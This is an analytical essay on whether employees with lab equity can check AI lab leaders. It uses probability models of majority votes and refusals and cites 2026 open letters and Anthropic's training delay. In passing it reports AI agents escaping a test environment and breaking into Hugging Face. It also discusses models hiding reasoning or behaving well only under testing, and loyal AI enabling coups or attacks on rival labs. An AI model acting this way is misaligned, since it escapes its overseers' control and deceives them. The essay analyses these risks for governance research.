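The voters have a financial interest in the result despite the lack of economic rights, because they also hold options and ordinary shares. If the halt would cut the share price by $20, it would cost Lena $2.4 million. Her vote is unlikely to decide the result, though. If it had a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so, voting against the halt would save her only $2,400 on average, and many people would give that up to vote as they thought right. The greater danger is that having $10 million in the company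 has already affected what she thinks is right, which a secret ballot would not correct.

Class E shares would probably be of little use as a check on decisive action. Suppose the trust's directors approve an attack on a rival's computers and the founders object. The founders and staff could in theory overrule the trust and replace those directors. But a listed company needs weeks to hold a vote, and it cannot ask 5,300 people about a secret plan without revealing it. The attack would be over before the votes were counted, unless the engineers needed to carry it out had refused.

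## 2026: staff as a check when they share one stake

In 2026 many lab employees said things, in open letters and to reporters, that might slow their companies down or alarm investors, and Anthropic postponed a training run in the month it listed on the stock market. Employees who cared only about the price of their shares would have avoided such statements, so money clearly doesn't decide everything. But most of these acts required little sacrifice, which makes them weak evidence of how staff would respond to an order worth billions of dollars to their company.

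### An open letter that the bosses signed

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 people published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". All of them worked at companies that build frontier models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and smaller labs such as Thinking Machines, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). A few days later Willison (2026) gave the number as 1,324.

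The signatories were worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than anyone can understand or control. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quoted their view that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Altman said the breach had forced the company to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

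Employees risked almost nothing by signing. The signatories did not ask any company to slow down yet, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they did not want a pause. Dario Amodei signed, as did several of Anthropic's other founders and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reproduces a statement OpenAI published in support of the letter's aim. An engineer does not risk her job by signing what her chief executive has signed, and some people may have signed because he did. The OpenAI staff who threatened to resign in November 2023 did take some risk.

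Staff at Google and OpenAI took a somewhat bigger risk earlier in the year by asking their own employers to turn down business that a competitor had lost. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company refused to let the military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Google and OpenAI were reportedly negotiating to take over the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. Nearly 1,000 of their employees signed a letter urging both companies to resist the military's pressure, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*.

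A purely financial motive does not easily explain that, though each person had little money at stake. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with the leading labs were worth up to $200 million each. If OpenAI had given up such a contract, an engineer who owned 0.0093% of the company, the fraction in Asplund's estimate, would have lost at most $18,600, even if all of it had been profit. Many people will give up that much for a principle, but far fewer have had to decide whether to give up $7 million.

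### What employees told Axios

Five days after Anthropic's listing, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Mills had spoken to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others thought the companies should stop training new models entirely. Employees also said they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

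These employees took a greater risk than the people who signed the July letter. If Anthropic had identified one of them as a source, she could have lost her job and all her unvested shares. With $5 million unvested and a 2% chance of discovery, her expected loss from talking to a reporter would have been $100,000, with no financial gain to offset it. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares fell below the $83 offer price at some point that week. There is no evidence that the Axios story caused the fall, but anyone who talked to Mills must have known that doing so might hurt the price.

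Mills's report is good evidence that people can own a large stake in a lab and still believe that its best product is dangerous. This suggests that equity changes beliefs less completely than its harshest critics suppose. The report is weaker evidence of how common such people are. Anthropic and OpenAI employ thousands of people, the report's word "many" rests on its sources' impressions, and some of those sources worked outside the companies. Neither company disputed the concern in its reply. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and OpenAI said that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

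The fears were also less damaging to shareholders than they might seem, because the same sources described breakthroughs that had shocked researchers. An investor might mainly conclude that the companies had far better models than anyone could buy. One option under discussion was to keep the strongest models inside the companies and sell products made with them. Employees who support that option can take the danger seriously and still expect their equity to make them rich.

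Besides, most of them kept working. Someone who thinks her lab should stop training but still helps it train may be staying for the money. She may also think that her replacement would be less careful, or that she can fix the problem from inside. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September over safety, acted on his fears more openly. On the day of the listing, he joined more than 100 protesters outside the company's headquarters, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026).

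### A delay that raised the share price

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. He wrote that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft, and that no incident had caused the delay.

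*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 people, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models to work on safety and security. It had already moved dozens in the preceding months. The company might extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the forecaster Lifland (2026) estimated that the delay would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue. He thought the model he used for this estimate gave a slightly low figure. Anthropic also said it would try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Lifland expected this to matter more, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks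 if the company kept doing it.

Anthropic's stock rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading, Parekh noted. Lena, the engineer with 120,000 shares, would have gained nearly $900,000 on paper that morning. The delay may not have caused the rise. The price had been swinging by similar amounts since the listing, an Anthropic spokesperson had told Mills the week before that the company had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security, and there had been rumours over the weekend of a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Whatever the cause, a decision that coincides with an 8% gain cannot show that staff would accept a large loss for safety.

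It was also the leaders' decision. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but said that at other times it doesn't. Either way, this is evidence about founders with $20 billion each and a majority of the votes, and nobody has reported what the other 5,300 employees thought.

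Staff help make the announcement believable. One commenter on the LessWrong post wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one model and was using its computers for the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that if the company were secretly racing ahead, someone would blow the whistle. That is plausible, since hundreds of engineers would know. Anthropic is now a listed company, so a false statement about its training could also mislead investors, and an employee who reported it to the SEC could qualify for legal protection and perhaps a reward. But nearly all those engineers own shares, and if the delay had helped raise the share price, exposing it as fake would probably lower the price again.

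### A slowdown for everyone

Lab leaders and staff have mostly asked for a slowdown that binds every company. In September the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). On the day he announced the delay, Amodei also called for laws on the pace of AI development, while Altman and Brockman proposed that the labs adopt shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability.

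Shareholders would lose much less in a shared slowdown than if their company stopped alone. The table gives made-up share prices for Lena's company, depending on what it and its main rival do.

| | The rival keeps racing | The rival slows down |
|---|---|---|
| **Her company keeps racing** | $83 | $110 |
| **Her company slows down** | $50 | $80 |

Whatever the rival does, Lena's shares are worth more if her own company keeps racing. If it slows down alone, she loses nearly $4 million. If both slow down, the companies keep their relative positions and she loses only $360,000. If people at both companies think the added safety is worth more than $3 a share, they would prefer slowing down together to racing together, but each company would still be tempted to race. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the term Axios used for the labs' position. It is sensible for Lena to support an agreement, but her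 support doesn't show that she would accept losing nearly $4 million if her company slowed down alone.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, went further and called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes rules to suit itself. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports his argument that large labs can absorb the fixed costs of risk assessments and audits, while makers of small custom models can't. A compliance bill of $100 million a year would be less than 0.01% of Anthropic's value, but 10% of the value of a start-up worth $1 billion. On this view, the staff of a leading lab could support strict rules and expect their shares to rise.

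Sacks has identified a real incentive, but parts of the plan would work against it. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help build its successor, which would slow the leading labs. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm even when they follow the rules. A company that only wanted protection from competitors would be unlikely to ask for either. VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates have long worried about small models that anyone can download and alter, so exempting them would have its own dangers.

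In September, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without asking for anything in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). A long slowdown on those terms would test the companies' sincerity better than a call for legislation. It might also give the lead to a more careless company, which is the usual argument against it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2026) that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" rather than each company's own decisions to slow down. By early December, Congress had not passed a law that would provide such pacing.

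### The unilateralist's curse

If talks on a shared slowdown fail, the leaders of one lab may conclude that they have to stop the other labs themselves. There is a statistical reason to distrust that judgment.

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine a group of scientists who accidentally create a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Most of them think the discovery is too dangerous to publish. One disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known. He may be as honest and well informed as the others, but when any member of a group can act alone, the one who most overestimates the benefits decides for everybody.

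The more people who can act, the greater the danger. If each of *N* labs has a chance *e* of wrongly concluding that it should attack its rivals, and their errors are independent, then

Chance that at least one attacks = 1 − (1 − *e*)^*N*

If each of five labs has an independent 10% chance of making the mistake, the chance that at least one of them makes it is 41%.

Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that people in this position give weight to the judgment of the others who could act, whether by discussing the evidence, deferring to a majority or an institution, or asking themselves why nobody else has acted yet. A lab planning a secret attack can hardly consult its targets, and telling a government might end the plan. But its leaders can ask their employees, who know the technology and may already know about the project. This is a reasonable remedy if the employees are likely to make different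 mistakes.

### Nine colleagues with the same shares

Suppose the leaders show their evidence to nine colleagues and follow the majority. If each colleague is right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority will be right 98% of the time, because at least five people would have to make the same mistake independently.

Now suppose that all nine own stock in the lab, and that in three cases out of ten this gives them a common bias, perhaps because the shares have just doubled and everyone trusts the leaders more than they deserve. In those cases each colleague is right only 40% of the time, and the majority only 27% of the time. Over all cases,

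0.7 × 98% + 0.3 × 27% ≈ 77%

The nine together are now slightly less accurate than one unbiased colleague, and asking more people doesn't solve the problem. About half of the fall from 98% comes from each person being less accurate on average, and the other half comes from their being wrong at the same time.

| Number of colleagues asked | How often the majority is right if errors are independent | How often it is right with the common bias |
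|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 68% |
| 9 | 98% | 77% |
| 101 | Almost 100% | 71% |

With 101 colleagues, the majority is nearly always right in the seven unbiased cases and nearly always wrong in the other three. A leader would also find the majority more convincing, because dozens of capable people gave the same answer. The same problem would arise if all of Anthropic's employees voted with their Class E shares.

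These inputs are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on the size of the bias. If the bias cut each colleague's accuracy to 70% instead of 40%, the majority would still be right 96% of the time. A shared bias does serious damage only if it makes the typical person more likely to be wrong than right. Research on company stock has not found an effect that large on a judgment like this one. At Google, a rise in the share price shifted employees' bets only slightly, but those employees had much less at stake than Anthropic's staff do.

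Paying everyone in cash would remove only one source of shared error. Colleagues at a lab also read the same internal reports, admire the same leaders and rely on the same safety tests. If a model has learned to behave well only during testing, its results will mislead employees whether or not they hold shares. Hiring can also make staff more alike. Anthropic's interview question about the stock falling to zero, which Fore described, may favour candidates who already trust the company to make such decisions.

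Bringing in outsiders should help more than asking more employees. If five of the nine judges have no stake and remain right 80% of the time in every case, the majority is right 93% of the time, even though the other four are as biased as before. Amodei wants the law to require "embedded evaluators", outside experts with roughly the same access as employees, and Anthropic has begun working with some. They would be well placed to judge a proposed decisive action if the leaders told them about it. But an evaluator who depends on the lab for her next contract may also be biased.

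### Twenty people who could refuse

Employees can also stop a plan without being asked for their opinion, by refusing to carry it out. Suppose an attack needs 20 people and the lab can't replace any of them in time. If each would refuse a wrong order with probability *r*, independently of the others, then

Chance that the order goes through = (1 − *r*)^20

If *r* is 20%, the order goes through only 1% of the time. Most of the 20 could be timid or mistaken and the check would still work, because one refusal is enough to stop the order. If *r* is 5%, the order goes through 36% of the time. Equity could plausibly lower *r* by that much. Someone who would have refused on a salary alone might go along with the plan because she has $10 million unvested, or because owning shares has made her more willing to believe her leaders.

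The last column of the table gives the result if a shared bias cuts the refusal rate to 5% in three cases out of ten and leaves it at 20% in the rest.

| People needed | Each refuses 20% of the time | Each refuses 5% of the time | A common bias in three cases out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1% | 36% | 12% |
| 3 | 51% | 86% | 62% |

Under the common bias, 20 people let the wrong order through 12% of the time. If they refused just as often on average but independently of one another, the figure would be 3%. The rate is higher under the common bias because several people tend to refuse in the unbiased cases, where one would have been enough, while in the biased cases nobody may refuse at all.

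A real lab could probably manage without some of its staff. If any 18 of the 20 could do the job, a wrong order would go through 21% of the time, even if each person had a 20% chance of refusing. Leaders would also choose the team and avoid anyone likely to object. Critch objected to pivotal acts partly because a lab planning one has to hire people who will tolerate it. A lab with 5,000 employees could instead pick the 20 least likely to refuse from its existing staff. They might be the people with the most equity, or the ones who most admire the chief executive.

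Staff can also block an order that is right. Suppose the leaders are correct that a rival is about to release something catastrophic, and that each of the 20 would mistakenly refuse to help 5% of the time. The lab would then act only 36% of the time. Anyone who agrees with Yudkowsky that a decisive action may one day be necessary has a reason to want fewer people with a veto. Those who fear a mistaken or self-serving attack more than a missed opportunity would accept the mistaken refusals.

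### When three people are enough

An AI that can write the attack software, choose the targets and watch for problems will reduce the number of people a lab needs. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) make this argument about seizing power in general. Leaders who wanted to seize a country have always needed soldiers, officials and other helpers, many of whom could refuse. If AI systems can do that work and are loyal to whoever controls them, a small group may no longer need anyone else's cooperation.

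With three people and a refusal rate of 20%, a wrong order goes through 51% of the time. To make the check as strong as it was with 20 people, each of the three would have to refuse 77% of the time. Few organisations could rely on a rate that high, especially when the leaders choose the three people.

Labs are already moving in this direction. In June, Anthropic argued in published research that its Claude models were writing the large majority of the code merged into its codebase, as Nolan reported. Staff still set the tasks and decide what to do with the results, so this doesn't mean three people could run the company. But each further step in automation reduces the number of people who have to agree to a plan, and may reduce the number who know about it. If the labs keep their strongest models for internal use, as some people who spoke to Mills expect, customers and outside researchers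 will also have fewer chances to notice what those models can do.

The AI might also refuse, unless someone had removed its training to refuse hacking requests. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to build models that won't help with a coup, and to check them for hidden loyalties. Such safeguards could replace some of the refusals lost to automation, and an AI has no shares to lose. But thousands of copies of one model would probably all give the same answer. If a few employees can secretly retrain it, the lab's safety depends on those employees and on how much they would lose by refusing.

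### Which way equity pulls

The calculations so far assume that equity makes staff more willing to go along with a wrong order. This may be false for an attack on a rival, because a government might respond by closing or seizing the company.

Suppose Lena has $10 million in shares and considers only her own finances. If success would quadruple the value of her shares and failure would make them worthless, the attack would make her money on average when its chance of success is above 25%. But losing almost everything would hurt her much more than becoming four times richer would help her. If losing half her wealth would hurt her about equally at any level of wealth, she should want much better odds. The table gives the lowest chance of success at which she should support the attack.

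| If the attack succeeds, her shares | Judging by the average result | With $1 million in other savings | With $7 million in other savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double in value | 50% | 79% | 66% |
| Quadruple in value | 25% | 65% | 47% |

For an employee with nearly all her wealth in the lab, equity is a reason to oppose a risky and unlawful attack. It is a weaker reason if she has already sold some shares, because the $7 million that would let her resign in protest also makes the gamble less frightening. If her leaders have convinced her that the attack has a 90% chance of success, her shares are a reason to support it in every column of the table.

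If the US government secretly approved an attack on a foreign lab, employees would have much less reason to fear that the attack would lead to their company being shut down. An AI skilled enough to hide the source of the attack would also lower the risk to shareholders. In either case, equity would give employees a stronger incentive to take part.

Lena may have opposed the attack beforehand because exposure would ruin the company. Once the attack has happened, she has the same reason to keep it secret, since her $10 million now depends on nobody finding out. So does a colleague who learns of the attack a month later, although he had no part in it. Equity could therefore make staff less willing to join an unlawful attack but also less willing to report one, and the second effect would reach far more people than the three or 20 who carried it out.

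A lab can keep training a model without attacking anyone and usually without breaking the law. Suppose Lena's team finds signs that a new model is hiding its reasoning, and has to choose between a year-long halt and a few more weeks of tests. The halt could cost her millions of dollars, while the tests would cost her almost nothing. Every colleague she might ask for advice owns the same stock, and each could honestly say that the evidence isn't yet strong enough. Because no one would have to give a dramatic order, staff would have no obvious moment to refuse.
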